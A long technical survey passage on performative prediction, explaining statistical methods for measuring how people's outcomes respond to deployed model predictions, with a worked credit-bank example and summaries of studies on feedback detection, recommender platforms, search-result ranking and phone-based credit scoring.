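To test their method, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues took the features of about 196,000 people from 2018 census data for California and simulated how their incomes would respond to predictions. In the main experiments, the simulated outcome was a linear function of the features, plus the prediction multiplied by a coefficient *a*, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. They fitted the old model to the real incomes and the new model to randomly shuffled incomes, so that the two would make very different predictions. Then they fitted regressions to data simulated under the old model and measured the regressions' errors on data simulated under the new one. They repeated each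 experiment ten times.

When the old model was linear and deterministic, including its prediction as an input made the regression less accurate. The regression couldn't separate the effect of the prediction from that of the features, and it attributed the whole outcome to the prediction, giving an estimate of (1 + a)ŷ. When the new model is deployed, the systematic error of this estimate for each person equals the full difference between the new and old predictions. A regression on the features alone is wrong by only a times that difference, so with a = 0.5, including the prediction doubles the systematic error.

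One further experiment added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the old model's predictions, another gave the model squares and products of the features as extra inputs, and a third rounded its predictions to four values. In each case, a regression that included the prediction as an input was about as accurate as one fitted to data from the new model itself. Without that input, the error grew with a.

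Further experiments tested how much variation the method needs. In the neural network experiments, the network that generated the direct effect had three hidden units, and including the prediction helped once the deployed network had more than three. Small amounts of random noise were also enough, but mainly because there were so many records. In the linear case, with noise of standard deviation 0.1, the slope has a standard error of about 0.02 with 200,000 records and about 0.3 with 1,000. In runs with 5,000 records, the errors grew and became more variable as the new model's predictions moved further from the old ones.

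Another experiment tested a regression of the wrong form on the income data, census data on travel times and a credit-scoring dataset. The regression was linear, but the true outcome equalled the prediction with probability p and the person's original label otherwise. Accuracy stayed high until the old and new predictions were nearly unrelated. When p was very small, however, leaving the prediction out of the regression gave slightly better results. This problem disappeared when the old model was less accurate. An accurate prediction is closely correlated with the outcome even if it has no effect on it, so a bank that has a good model but uses a badly specified regression can find an apparent response where there is almost none.

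These experiments show that the method works when its assumptions hold. They provide no evidence about whether the assumptions hold for real borrowers, because the authors chose the response function themselves.

### From the effect of a prediction to sensitivity

The slope a describes how outcomes respond to a prediction, whereas ε describes how the data respond to the model's parameters θ. To connect them under outcome performativity, suppose that each unit of change in a prediction moves that applicant's outcome by at most a, and each unit of change in θ moves any applicant's prediction by at most L.

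Now compare the same applicant's record under two models, θ and θ′. The features are the same, and so is the noise, since it stands for things like illness that don't depend on the forecast. Only the outcome differs, by at most a times the difference in predictions, which is at most aL‖θ − θ′‖. Pairing every applicant with themselves in this way turns D(θ) into D(θ′) without moving any record further than that. The Wasserstein-1 distance between the two distributions is therefore also at most aL‖θ − θ′‖. By Perdomo and colleagues' definition of sensitivity, it follows that

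ε ≤ aL.

Comparing a few deployments gives only a lower bound on ε, while this method gives an upper bound. It also avoids trying many directions of change in θ, because the bank can calculate L from its own model and estimate the single number a from thousands of applicants with different predictions.

The bound is tighter if L is an average over applicants, because the Wasserstein-1 distance depends only on average movement. Suppose the bank has a linear model with ten independent features, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and outcomes respond with a slope of 0.2. A change of length 1 in θ can move one applicant's prediction by as much as √10, or 3.16, so the worst-case bound is ε ≤ 0.63. For half the squared error, γ is 1 and β is 3.16, counting only changes in the outcome. The contraction factor could then be as high as 2, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that retraining converges.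 But the same change in θ moves predictions by at most 1 on average across applicants. This gives ε ≤ 0.2 and a contraction factor of at most 0.63 (the actual factor is 0.2), so retraining must converge.

The value of *a* must cover every prediction that the bank might make. Unless the bank assumes a linear response, it could again miss a steep part of the response between the predictions in its file. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) likewise estimates local sensitivity at the observed deployments and establishes the uniform bounds on contraction separately.

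The slope of M isn't enough either if a prediction changes the spread of outcomes, as in the earlier example, where the slope was 0.5 but ε was about 1.65. For retraining, the bank can avoid this problem by estimating how the prediction changes the loss gradient at a fixed model. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that their identification conditions also apply to other continuous functions of the features, outcome and prediction. For common losses, the gradient is such a function.

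The bound fails when the features respond. Suppose applicants close credit cards to improve their scores, moving that feature by 0.8 for each unit of change in θ, while their arrears don't respond to the prediction. Then a and aL are both 0, but ε is 0.8. The three routes above don't identify the response of the features, so the bank would have to measure it separately.

Estimation is also harder when one person's prediction affects other people's outcomes. Suppose an outcome rises by 0.5 per unit of a person's own prediction and by 0.3 per unit of the average prediction among their acquaintances. Changing one person's prediction would reveal only the 0.5, but a new model that raises everyone's prediction by one unit would raise the outcome by 0.8. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that a regression on past records can recover the 0.8 if people's acquaintances receive, on average, the same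 prediction as they do. This is plausible where people mostly know others like themselves. The condition fails when the variation comes from independent noise in each prediction, because the noise makes people's predictions differ from those of their acquaintances.

### Using repeated interactions with a platform

The methods so far treat each person as a single record, but a digital platform interacts with the same people repeatedly. *Causal Inference out of Control* (Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) shows how to use the order of events to identify the platform's effect on them. The method doesn't need random recommendations, and it still works when users' behavior changes what the platform observes about them.

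Let xₜ be what a user watches in week t and uₜ what the platform then recommends. The model is

xₜ = f(xₜ₋₁) + g(uₜ₋₁) + ξₜ

uₜ = h(xₜ) + r(uₜ₋₁).

This week's viewing depends on last week's viewing, last week's recommendations and an independent shock ξₜ, such as a news event. This week's recommendations depend on this week's viewing and last week's recommendations. The goal is to estimate how much average viewing next week would change if someone changed only this week's recommendations.

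Suppose two users each watched four hours of videos this week. Last week the platform recommended two hours to the first user and six to the second, because a news event had made the second user watch more. It now recommends half of this week's viewing plus half of last week's recommendation, which gives three hours for the first user and five for the second. If they watch 2.9 and 3.5 hours next week, the extra two hours of recommendations have added 0.6 hours of viewing, or 0.3 per hour recommended. The platform followed a fixed rule throughout, but it recommended different amounts to two users with the same current viewing because the rule also uses past recommendations.

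Cheng and colleagues prove that this comparison works under two conditions. First, shocks must affect viewing in two consecutive periods, and each must be able to push viewing to any level. The earlier shock gives users different past recommendations, and the later one lets users with different pasts reach the same current viewing. Second, the platform's recommendations must respond to viewing in a way that carries these differences forward. One shock is not enough in general, but it can be in a linear system if the researcher sees an additional period of data.

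The second condition rules out a platform that has no memory of its past recommendations. Cheng and colleagues show that a recommender that updates its parameters by one gradient step each period meets the condition except at a few step sizes, including the one that fits the latest data exactly. Full retraining on only the latest data therefore removes the variation that this method needs, while partial updates preserve it.

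The paper proposes two estimators. The first groups users by their current viewing, compares those who received different recommendations within each group, and averages the results over all groups. It fails if some group never received the recommendation of interest. The second, for linear systems, subtracts the part that current viewing predicts from both the recommendations and next week's viewing, then regresses what remains of next week's viewing on what remains of the recommendations. The paper proves that the second estimator's average squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n with n users, assuming no random shock to viewing in the last period.

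The first estimator was tested in a simulator with 2,000 users and 1,000 items on four topics. Users rated an item one point higher if they had seen its topic in their last three recommendations. The aim was to estimate one user's average rating if the system recommended a particular topic. For a widely used type of recommender that kept learning from ratings, the true value was about 4.76. The estimate from 751 rounds was 4.68, or 4.74 after averaging over repeated resamples of the data. With random recommendations, the true value was 4.65 and the corresponding estimates were 4.58 and 4.61.

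The estimator was fairly accurate even though it accounted for only the previous round and the simulated users remembered three. Accounting for all three made it unusable, because about 4 of the 27 combinations of past ratings never occurred together with the topic. Estimating an effect also requires comparing ratings under one topic with ratings under another. Accounting for two past rounds often left too few records to estimate ratings for the other three topics.

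They also applied their approach to avocado sales in two regions of the United States from 2015 to 2018, treating the price as the platform's action and the quantity sold as consumption. Accounting for one past period, they estimated the logarithm of sales at 14.95 under high prices and 15.11 under low ones, so high prices reduced sales by about 15%. The estimates barely changed when they accounted for three periods. With nine periods, the data lacked the high-price observations needed for about a quarter of cases. The effect is therefore easier to estimate when fewer past periods need to be accounted for. No experiment measured the true effect of the price.

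A simulation with 256 records tested the effect of wrongly assuming a short memory. When older events mattered no more than recent ones, this assumption gave more accurate estimates than accounting for the whole history if the data had at least 8 dimensions. When older events mattered at least ten times as much, it did so only with about 77 dimensions or more. In that case, the benefit of estimating fewer quantities outweighs the bias from the wrong assumption only when there are few records relative to the number of dimensions.

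Lasting shocks are a more serious problem for real platforms. In the two-user example, the news event might have given the second user an interest that directly adds 0.4 hours to next week's viewing. The difference between the users would then be 1.0 hours instead of 0.6, and the estimated effect would be 0.5 instead of 0.3. Collecting data on more users wouldn't reduce this bias.

The estimated effect also differs from sensitivity because it covers only one week, while ε in the basic theory describes the data once people have fully responded. If half of each week's viewing carries over to the next and the platform keeps the higher recommendations in place, an effect of 0.3 in the first week eventually grows to 0.6. To calculate sensitivity, the researcher would also need to know how much a change in the platform's parameters alters its recommendations.

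### What the records need to contain

All of the regression methods need a record of what the model predicted. If the bank saved only features and outcomes, it can learn how they were related under the old model, but that relationship changes when it deploys a new one. If outcomes respond linearly to predictions with slope a, a result from Mendler-Dünner and colleagues implies that the average squared error rises by a² times the average squared difference between the old and new predictions. With a = 0.5 and a typical difference of 2, the increase is 1. They also observe that standard benchmark datasets rarely include the predictions made at the time.

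A bank with a deterministic model can recompute its predictions later if it keeps the model and the exact inputs. It can't recover random noise it didn't save. The records must also contain every feature the model used. If they omit income, applicants with identical records will seem to have received different predictions by chance, when the ones with worse predictions had lower incomes. The regression will then attribute part of the effect of low income to the prediction.

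When a person acts on a prediction, it helps to save the action too. People usually act on the predictions in the decision support systems that *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) considers, in areas such as healthcare and child welfare. A bank that saves the loan officer's decisions can check whether predictions affect borrowers mainly through those decisions.

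When a system chooses at random, it is also useful to record the probability of each choice. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) proposes saving the item shown, another item the system could have shown instead, and the relative probability of each. Comparing users for whom the system might have shown either item identifies an average effect, even if unrecorded preferences influenced which pair of items was available. For a generative model, developers can calculate these probabilities from those the model assigns to each token, a short piece of text. The method averages over the pairs the system considered, so it doesn't give the largest possible slope, which the bound aL requires.

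Saved probabilities also help show when a new model is too different from the old one to evaluate. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) tested this for rules that choose which people receive a limited resource. Its estimates give more weight to past choices that the new rule would make more often than the old one, so a few records can dominate the estimate if the two rules disagree. Across 540 test settings, the effective number of records after weighting had a correlation of −0.41 with the error. A low effective number is therefore a useful warning sign, though an estimate can still be inaccurate when the number is high.

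## Adding random noise to live predictions

A bank with a deterministic model can create the randomness its records lack by making small random changes to the model's predictions. Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013) showed how to do this in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*. The problem arose in a search engine's advertising team, whose classifier judged whether a search query and an ad had a property called "shoppiness". Other teams wanted to use its output, for example to show seller ratings beside shoppy ads. If the ratings attracted more clicks, and the classifier treated clicks as a sign of shoppiness, it would rate those ads as even shoppier a week later. In their reply to reviewers for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Wager and colleagues wrote that this worry had already delayed some collaborations.

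The model stays fixed in this loop. Human raters label examples once, at the start, so the team can't see whether later predictions are right. Today's prediction changes the features that the model uses to compute tomorrow's. The bank has a similar problem if it reviews its credit-card customers every month. It forecasts each customer's arrears partly from their balance and charges more interest when the forecast is high. The interest adds to the balance, which raises next month's forecast.

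Wager and colleagues define feedback as the difference between the prediction a model makes and the one it would have made if it had never published any. The second prediction cannot be observed while the model is live. Switching the model off for some customers would reveal it, but in a large company other software may depend on the predictions, and it may be unclear what that software should do without them.

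### How the noise becomes an experiment

For the bank, the method has five steps.

1. Compute this month's forecast ŷₜ for each customer as usual.
2. Draw a random number ν for each customer, independently of everything else, with mean zero and a small standard deviation σ.
3. Set the interest rate from ŷₜ + ν instead of ŷₜ, and save both numbers.
4. A month later, compute the new forecast ŷₜ₊₁ from the customer's new features.
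5. Regress ŷₜ₊₁ on ν.

In the linear case, the new forecast is

ŷₜ₊₁ = u + c(ŷₜ + ν),

where u is the forecast without feedback and c is the feedback slope. Regressing ŷₜ₊₁ on ŷₜ would not give c, because customers with large balances this month tend to have large balances next month at any interest rate. The noise is unrelated to both u and ŷₜ, so its covariance with the new forecast is cσ². Dividing by σ², the variance of the noise, gives c. With a slope of 0.3, customers who drew +0.1 have forecasts 0.06 higher the next month, on average, than customers who drew −0.1.

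The noise serves the same purpose as random assignment in a clinical trial, and it is a deliberate version of the randomness that Mendler-Dünner and colleagues list as their first route to identification. The bank doesn't need to know how the feedback travels, whether through balances, missed payments or some other system that reads the forecasts. A recession that raises everyone's forecast alike doesn't bias the estimate, because it affects customers with positive and negative noise equally. Because the bank adds new noise every month, the method also works at a stable point, where refitting barely changes the model and past records may no longer identify the effect.

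*Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (Chamandy, Muralidharan and Wager, 2015) stresses that every team that uses the forecast should see only the noisy value, because the regression misses any feedback that passes through a team that sees the raw forecast.

### Fitting a curved response

Feedback is rarely linear. Suppose, as in the earlier example of the expensive tariff, its slope is 1.4 over a short range of forecasts and 0.3 elsewhere. With Gaussian noise, a linear regression estimates the average slope at the published forecasts. If a tenth of those forecasts lie in the steep range, the estimate is 0.41, and the bank doesn't learn that the slope reaches 1.4.

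To recover the whole curve f, Wager and colleagues assume that feedback is additive, meaning that a published value y adds f(y) to the next prediction, whoever the customer is. They then fit two regressions. The first predicts ŷₜ₊₁ from the raw forecast ŷₜ alone and so captures trends, persistence and the average effect of the noise. Subtracting its prediction leaves

f(ŷₜ + ν) − (the average of f(ŷₜ + ν) over all possible draws of ν) + an error unrelated to ν.

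The second regression finds the curve f that best explains this remainder. Wager and colleagues build f from splines, which are smooth curves made of joined polynomial pieces, and add a jump wherever they expect one. With this choice, both regressions are ordinary least squares. They consider it reasonable, for their applications, that the analyst has to say in advance where a jump might be.

Only differences in f affect the remainder, so the data can't determine f's overall level. The authors arbitrarily set the average feedback to zero. This doesn't affect the slope, but it means the method can't measure how much feedback has raised all the predictions together.

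### How many predictions it takes

In the linear case, the standard error of the estimated slope is approximately

s / (σ√n),

where n is the number of customers and s is the typical spread of next month's forecasts among customers with the same forecast this month. To have an 80% chance of detecting a slope c at the usual 5% significance level, the bank needs a standard error of c/2.8. This requires

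n = (2.8s / (cσ))².

Suppose s is 0.5 and the bank wants to detect a slope of 0.1. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, it needs (2.8 × 0.5 / (0.1 × 0.1))², or 19,600 customers. If it skipped the first regression, all the variation between customers would remain, s would be 1, and it would need 78,400 customers.

| Noise standard deviation | Customers needed | Squared error added per forecast |
|---|---|---|
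| 0.05 | 78,400 | 0.0025 |
| 0.1 | 19,600 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 4,900 | 0.04 |

Independent noise adds its own variance to the average squared error. Multiplying the last two columns gives 196 in every row, so the total added squared error is the same whether the bank adds a little noise for many customers or more noise for a few. Using less noise avoids a large added error for any one customer, but it requires more customers than a small bank may have.

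A bank with too few customers can combine data from several months, because the regression needs only the old forecast, the noise added to it and the new forecast. But the formula assumes independent errors, and the same customer's errors in different months are probably correlated. The legal objection to setting interest rates partly at random applies even when the noise is small.

The best noise distribution depends on how the harm from prediction errors is measured. If only the largest error matters, Wager and colleagues suggest adding either +ε or −ε at random, which gives the greatest variance possible within those limits. Noise spread uniformly between −ε and ε has a third of the variance, so it needs three times as many predictions for the same precision. In their experiments they used Gaussian noise, which occasionally produces a large error. If harm is measured by squared error instead,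 Gaussian and two-point noise with the same variance do equal harm and estimate a linear slope equally well.

### Tests with simulated feedback

Wager and colleagues first simulated six feedback functions, including one with no feedback. Each simulation had 100,000 pairs of old and new predictions, and the standard deviation was 0.5 for the natural noise and 0.25 for the added noise. They measured predictions in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that an event happens to the probability that it doesn't. The estimates followed the true curve closely in all six cases, though less well for high probabilities, where there were few predictions. These tests were easy because a linear slope would have had a standard error below 0.01 by the formula above, and the feedback was additive, as the method assumes.

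Their pilot study deliberately broke that assumption. They took about 100,000 historical records from a classifier in use at the search engine, fitted the model on half and simulated feedback on the rest, using about six rules. A typical rule raised a feature by a random amount in the next period if that feature was high and the published log-odds were above 0, so the effect depended on the feature as well as the prediction. Over five periods with added noise of 0.1, the method recovered the general shape of the best additive approximation, including a jump at 0, although the fit was imperfect.

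The pilot shows that the method tolerates some violation of additivity, but it didn't measure any real feedback. One NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that without the size of the natural noise, readers can't tell whether 0.1 is a small or large disturbance. The authors replied that the company had refused to release more detail because spammers could exploit it.

### Subtracting the feedback

Once the bank has an estimate of the slope, it can subtract the estimated feedback from the next forecast:

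corrected forecast = ŷₜ₊₁ − ĉ(ŷₜ + ν).

It must subtract the effect of the noise as well as that of the old forecast, since customers responded to their sum.

Wager and colleagues compare how much squared error results from ignoring linear feedback and from correcting for it. Ignoring feedback with slope c adds c² times the average squared forecast. Correcting for it adds the variance of the estimated slope times the average squared forecast, plus σ² for the noise. Suppose the average squared forecast is 5 and the bank uses the 19,600 customers and noise of 0.1 from the table. If the slope is 0.1, ignoring the feedback adds 0.05 to the squared error, while correcting for it adds about 0.016. If the slope is 0.05, ignoring the feedback adds only 0.0125, so the correction would increase the error.

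Chamandy and colleagues' motivating example was a classifier of queries' commercial intent that used the price of ad clicks as an input. If the ad system fetched more ads for queries that looked commercial, competition among advertisers would raise the price and make those queries look even more commercial. The researchers tested the correction by simulating a year of weekly predictions for 100,000 items, with a true feedback slope of 0.3. These settings imply that uncorrected predictions end up about 35% too large.

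The simulation used three noise levels, with standard deviations of 0.1, 0.7 and 1.3. At 0.1, the early corrected predictions were about as bad as uncorrected ones, and the error then fell quickly but unevenly. The 0.7 level worked well. At 1.3, the early predictions were poor, and the extra precision later in the year didn't make up for it. The simulation matched the method's assumptions exactly, including that only the previous week's prediction matters, so it shows the trade-off under ideal conditions.

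The correction suits a classifier better than the bank. A higher click price doesn't make a query more commercial, so the extra predicted intent is an error. But if higher interest pushes a customer into arrears, a forecast that leaves out this feedback describes a customer who was never charged that interest. The bank would want to know the slope but should keep its effect in the forecast.

### From feedback to sensitivity

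The feedback slope c measures only how one customer's published forecast changes that customer's next forecast under a fixed model, so it is not the sensitivity ε. The bank can get better evidence about ε from the same noise by regressing arrears on it, which estimates the average response of outcomes to predictions. To get the constant *a* in the earlier bound ε ≤ aL, the bank would still have to fit the whole response curve or assume that the response is linear.

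The bank can also regress each feature on the noise to estimate that feature's response, which the methods based on past records couldn't identify. These separate estimates are useful because the feedback slope c combines the responses of all the features, weighted by the model. If higher interest raises a customer's balance but also makes them apply for fewer new cards, the two effects on the next forecast can cancel, making c zero even though the data have changed.

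However, adding noise to individual forecasts does not change the model. Among 100,000 customers, noise of 0.1 typically moves the average forecast by only 0.0003, so competitors who react to the bank's general level of interest rates will see no change. Applicants who learn which features the model rewards will see no change either, because the same rule still produces the raw forecast. Munro, Wager and Xu (2021) find in *Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium* that a standard randomized trial in a market estimates the direct effect of a treatment, but that estimating the indirect effect through prices requires further information. *Experimenting in Equilibrium* (2019) uses small local randomization to predict such indirect effects, but it needs a model of how people affect one another.

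The method can also miss slow responses. Suppose raising a customer's forecast by one unit raises their later forecasts by 0.1 after one month and by a further 0.2 after three months. A regression on last month's noise would capture only the 0.1. The bank could also regress on older noise, since every draw is independent. But some customers may respond only to a lasting change, for example by closing their account after six months of high interest. Noise redrawn every month rarely keeps interest high for that long, so the bank would have to keep each customer's noise fixed for longer.

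Small noise also provides only weak evidence about the effects of large changes. With noise of 0.1, customers with a forecast near 2 almost never receive a published value of 3. The fitted curve fills that gap with data from customers whose forecasts already lie between 2 and 3, relying on additivity, which implies that they respond in the same way. If people with high forecasts are already in debt and more sensitive to interest, the curve mixes differences between customers with the effect of the forecast. Wager and colleagues suggest letting feedback depend on the prediction a customer would have received without feedback, but that prediction can't be observed, and they leave the problem open.

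### Randomizing the whole prediction

The test in *Actions Have Consequences* replaces yes-or-no predictions with coin tosses instead of adding small noise. Even with this large intervention, detecting a small effect can take thousands of applicants. Suppose 10% of applicants default after a prediction of "repay" and 12% after a prediction of "default". The paper's sample-size formula gives about 1,880 applicants per group, but that gives only about a 50% chance of detecting the difference, because the formula sets the expected test statistic equal to the significance threshold. An 80% chance requires about 3,800 per group.

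The authors call the effects too small to detect with a given sample "regions of indistinguishability". They found a real example in data from a fashion website that had randomly placed recommended items on the left, centre or right of a page. They treated placement as the prediction and clicks as the outcome, and found an effect in the full menswear dataset (p = 0.014). In repeated samples of size 100,000, however, the test detected the effect only 52% of the time, because it was tiny and clicks were rare. Placement isn't really a prediction about the user, so this result is evidence about the test's power but little evidence about how common performativity is.

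### Separating self-caused drift from outside drift

A model can also change which people appear in a continuous stream of data. If a bank approves certain applicants, similar people may hear about it and apply. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls a change in the features alone a covariate shift and a change in how features relate to outcomes a concept shift. An ordinary drift detector can show that applicants have changed but not whether the model caused it.

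In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues separate the two causes by assigning predictions in a checkerboard pattern. They divide the range of one feature, such as income, into bands and predict "repay" in one band and "default" in the next, regardless of what a model would predict. After a fixed number of applicants, called a trial, they swap the predictions.

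Within each trial, they measure how the density of each true class changes between the first and last applicants. They do this separately for applicants whom the checkerboard classified correctly and incorrectly, then test whether the two sets of changes differ. If correct predictions attract similar applicants, density grows where the predictions are correct, and the growth moves to the other band after a swap. A recession that steadily brings in more low-income applicants changes the density in the same direction before and after a swap, so it contributes about equally to both sets. A seasonal cycle with the same timing as the swaps could still make the test give the wrong result.

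The main simulations used 100,000 data points, trials of 1,000 points and 50 repetitions per setting. Each time a prediction matched a chosen target, the simulator made similar data points more likely, and the size of that increase was the feedback strength. Detection improved with stronger feedback and longer trials. When matching predictions instead made similar points less likely, the test detected feedback of strength 0.001 in half the runs and 0.01 in all of them.

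Sudden outside changes did little harm unless they came more often than the swaps. Gradual drift also had little effect in the simulations, but the authors describe a case where it would. If a cluster of applicants moves from one band to another during a trial, the test gives a false alarm or misses real feedback. False alarms occurred in 0% to 20% of runs, depending on the setting. The authors consider this low, but 20% is far above the 1% implied by their significance threshold.

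For comparison, they ran two standard drift detectors, ADWIN and DDM, with a simple classifier that predicted 1 for positive feature values and 0 otherwise. ADWIN detected all but the weakest feedback, and did so better than the checkerboard. DDM, which detects drift from rising prediction errors, never detected the feedback, which could make the classifier more accurate in these experiments. Neither detector can show whether the model caused a change, so the bank could not tell from an ADWIN alarm whether its forecasts or the economy were responsible.

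The checkerboard must control most of the predictions. The detection rate fell from 100% to 58% when the simple classifier handled a quarter of the data, and to 4% when it handled half. The classifier's own feedback soon drove the data to a stable state with little left to detect. Narrower bands raised the rate to 100% when the classifier handled a quarter of the data, but only to 12% when it handled half.

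Gower-Winter and colleagues found no real dataset with known feedback of this kind, so they added simulated feedback to three existing ones. Detection was nearly perfect for water quality and loan approvals, except when the feedback was weakest. It failed at every feedback strength for credit-card fraud, where only 0.172% of transactions were fraudulent. Using the method on real loan applicants would also require the bank to give some of them predictions it knows are probably wrong, which is much worse than adding noise of 0.1 to a forecast.

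## Field measurements of how people respond to a model

Most tests so far used simulated responses, but a few researchers have measured how real people react to a rule or to a change in one. Their measurements come from search pages, a phone app and public schools. None of them is a direct estimate of ε, so each has to be converted before anyone can compare it with a convergence threshold.

### Performative power

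Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a way for regulators to measure how much influence a digital platform has over its users. Let z(u) be the data of participant u under the current model, and z_f(u) the data the same person would produce if the platform took action f instead. Performative power is

P = the largest value, over all actions f in a set F, of the average over participants of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

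The investigator chooses the set F of possible actions and the distance between data points.

In the arrears example with a slope of 0.5, suppose the bank's forecast is now 1 and every borrower responds equally. If the bank could publish any forecast from 0 to 3, it could change each borrower's arrears by at most 1 unit, by publishing 3, so P is 1. If it could move the forecast by at most 0.1, P would be 0.05. The sensitivity ε is 0.5 in both cases, because it is the change in the data divided by the change in the model. It also covers every pair of models, while P only compares alternatives with the current one.

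Another difference is that P measures changes in each person's data. Suppose a new model led some borrowers to pay off their arrears while an equal number fell behind by the same amounts. The distribution of arrears wouldn't change, but P would be positive. The Wasserstein-1 distance between the current distribution and any alternative is therefore at most P, and Hardt and colleagues conclude that any two models in the set produce distributions at most 2P apart. If P is 0.5, the sensitivity ratio for two models at least 2 apart can't exceed 0.5. The ratio could be much larger for closer models, so low performative power doesn't prove that retraining converges.

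Low performative power limits what a firm can gain by steering people. Hardt and colleagues prove that a model fitted to data from any past deployment has an average loss at most 4LP above the best achievable, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss changes with the data and P is the firm's performative power.

Because P is a maximum over a set of actions, the effect of any one of them is a lower bound on P. Hardt and colleagues use this to turn existing studies of display position into lower bounds. In their setup, a platform scores items for each viewer and shows the top two in order. The causal effect of position is the average change in the probability that a viewer consumes the top item when the platform swaps the two. P is at least as large as this effect, and the proof has three steps.

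1. Let the platform change any score by up to the largest gap between any viewer's top two scores. One of the available actions then swaps the two items for every viewer at once.
2. Describe each viewer by the probability of consuming each item, and measure distance by adding up the absolute changes. This sum is at least as large as the change for the top item alone.
3. Assume that what one viewer consumes doesn't depend on what the platform shows to others. Swapping the items for everyone then has the same average effect as swapping them for one viewer at a time.

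Their worked example uses a 2015 study of search advertising by Sridhar Narayanan and Kirthi Kalyanam. Ads in the first slot differ from ads in the second in quality as well as position, because the search engine places them by score. To account for this, Narayanan and Kalyanam used regression discontinuity, which compares cases just above and just below a threshold where the treatment changes. An ad that barely won the first slot should be much like one that barely missed it. They fitted a straight line to the click rates on each side of the threshold, using only scores near it and allowing for differences between keywords. The jump between the two lines at the threshold estimates the effect of the slot.

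The estimate was 0.0048 extra clicks per impression, or about one more click for every 208 times the ad appeared. The average click rate in the second slot was 0.02326, so this is a 21% rise (0.0048/0.02326). Hardt and colleagues treat each search as a separate viewer and conclude that P is at least 0.0048. They use the point estimate without a margin for sampling error.

The estimate applies to ads with nearly equal scores, while the action in the theorem also swaps ads whose scores are far apart. Users may respond differently to those swaps. Near ties matter most for sensitivity, though, because a small update to the scoring model swaps only ads that were nearly tied. Suppose the gap between the top two scores is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. Lowering every top ad's score by 0.01 swaps the ads in 1% of searches, so average clicks on the top ad fall by only 0.000048. The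 response of the whole population is therefore smooth, even though each affected search changes abruptly.

### Rearranging a search page

Experiments can also measure position effects without the search engine's cooperation. For *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) wrote a browser extension that rearranges the results page before the user sees it, usually in about 40 milliseconds. Their question came from an antitrust case in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion in 2017 for moving rival shopping-comparison services down the results and showing its own in prominent boxes.

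The experiment ran from September 2023 to January 2024 with 85 participants, who searched as they normally would. For each Google search, the extension randomly showed either the original page or one of six altered versions. Three of these swapped two of the top three results, two hid ads or shopping boxes, and one did both. A repeated search kept the same arrangement so participants wouldn't see results move. The researchers discarded each person's first four days of clicks, in case awareness of the study affected their behavior, and removed clicks for which the extension couldn't reliably identify the results. This left 45,625 clicks, 98.9% of them on Google.

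Google's first result got 43% of clicks in its usual place and 24% when shown second. This is a drop of 19 percentage points, or 44% of the original rate, though the paper's introduction gives 42%.

| Change to the Google page | Fall in clicks on the first result |
|---|---|
| Down one place | 44% |
| Down two places | about 63% |
| Shopping box added | 23% |
| Ads and shopping box added | 44% |
| Down one place, shopping box added | 53% |
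| Down one place, ads and shopping box added | 66% |

The last four rows cover only searches for which Google returned a shopping box, about 3.2% of the total. The extension could hide a box but not create one, so the researchers treated the page without the box as the baseline.

By a rough calculation, the 19-point fall has a 95% margin of error of about 1.6 points if the extension divided the Google clicks evenly among the seven arrangements, giving each about 6,400. Searches with a shopping box had only around 200 clicks per arrangement, so the 66% fall in the last row, a drop of 25 points, has a margin of about 8 points. These margins assume independent clicks, but only 85 people made all the clicks and one person's clicks tend to be alike, so the real margins are wider. The effect on Bing looked even larger, but it comes from only about 600 searches, and the authors advise caution.

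The experiment identifies how people respond to a rule, in this case a page layout, in one search at a time, but not what would happen if Google changed its ranking for everyone. The design assumes that a rearranged page doesn't affect how someone behaves in later searches. That is plausible for an occasional swap that nobody notices, but if the ranking became permanently worse, people might learn to scroll further or use another search engine. An earlier experiment on Bing, part of the Commission's investigation, had to stop after a week because users were sensitive to the loss of quality. A lasting change would also give websites a reason to buy ads or rewrite their pages, which they don't have when 85 people see altered results.

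In every arrangement, the result the extension showed first got the most clicks on average. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues infer that all of these rankings are close to stable under retraining, at least for methods that don't personalise the order. A search engine that ranked results by raw click counts would tend to keep whatever order it started with. The convergence theorem allows only one stable point, so its conditions can't all hold for such an engine. Google's top result still drew more clicks in first place than its second or third result did when moved there, so Google's order had some merit.

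The estimate for a shopping site assumes that 80% of its visitors from links arrive through Google, and that 70% of those come while the site is among the top two results. The 66% loss is reduced by a fifth, to about 53%, because the effect may be smaller in second place. Google could then redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30%, of the site's traffic.

The participants were people the researchers knew or contacted by email, so the exact percentages may not hold for other users. The Commission's 2017 decision reported an effect of similar size in the United Kingdom when a result moved down two places, which is some evidence that the effect holds across populations and over several years. However, its size depends on the search. When the top result was moved down, it tended to lose a larger share of its clicks if Google had more candidate results, or if a specialised result, such as a block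 of news or images, appeared between its old and new positions.

### Paying people to change how they use their phones

Digital lenders in Kenya score borrowers partly on how they use their phones, and have seen borrowers change their behavior to get a better score. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) built an app that reproduces this situation and tested it on 1,557 people. The participants were adults with smartphones who could travel to a research centre in Nairobi, according to the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026), the latest version of the study.

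Each week, the app gave every participant a random challenge. In a control week, they received 50 shillings and didn't have to change anything. In other weeks, the app paid for one behavior, for example 3 shillings for each text sent after 6pm, up to 1,000 shillings. The rate varied at random, and some participants lost money for each text or call. Participants agreed to take part before they saw the week's challenge, so the challenge couldn't influence who agreed. However, the analysis leaves out weeks in which a participant failed to upload their data, and the challenge could have affected who uploaded.

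To turn the responses into costs, the authors assume that a person who would naturally make x₀ calls a week pays a cost of ½c(x − x₀)² in effort and inconvenience for making x calls instead. If each call earns w cents, the best choice is

x = x₀ + w/c.

A small c means the behavior is easy to change. The last column below shows the result of this formula for a reward of 1 cent per action.

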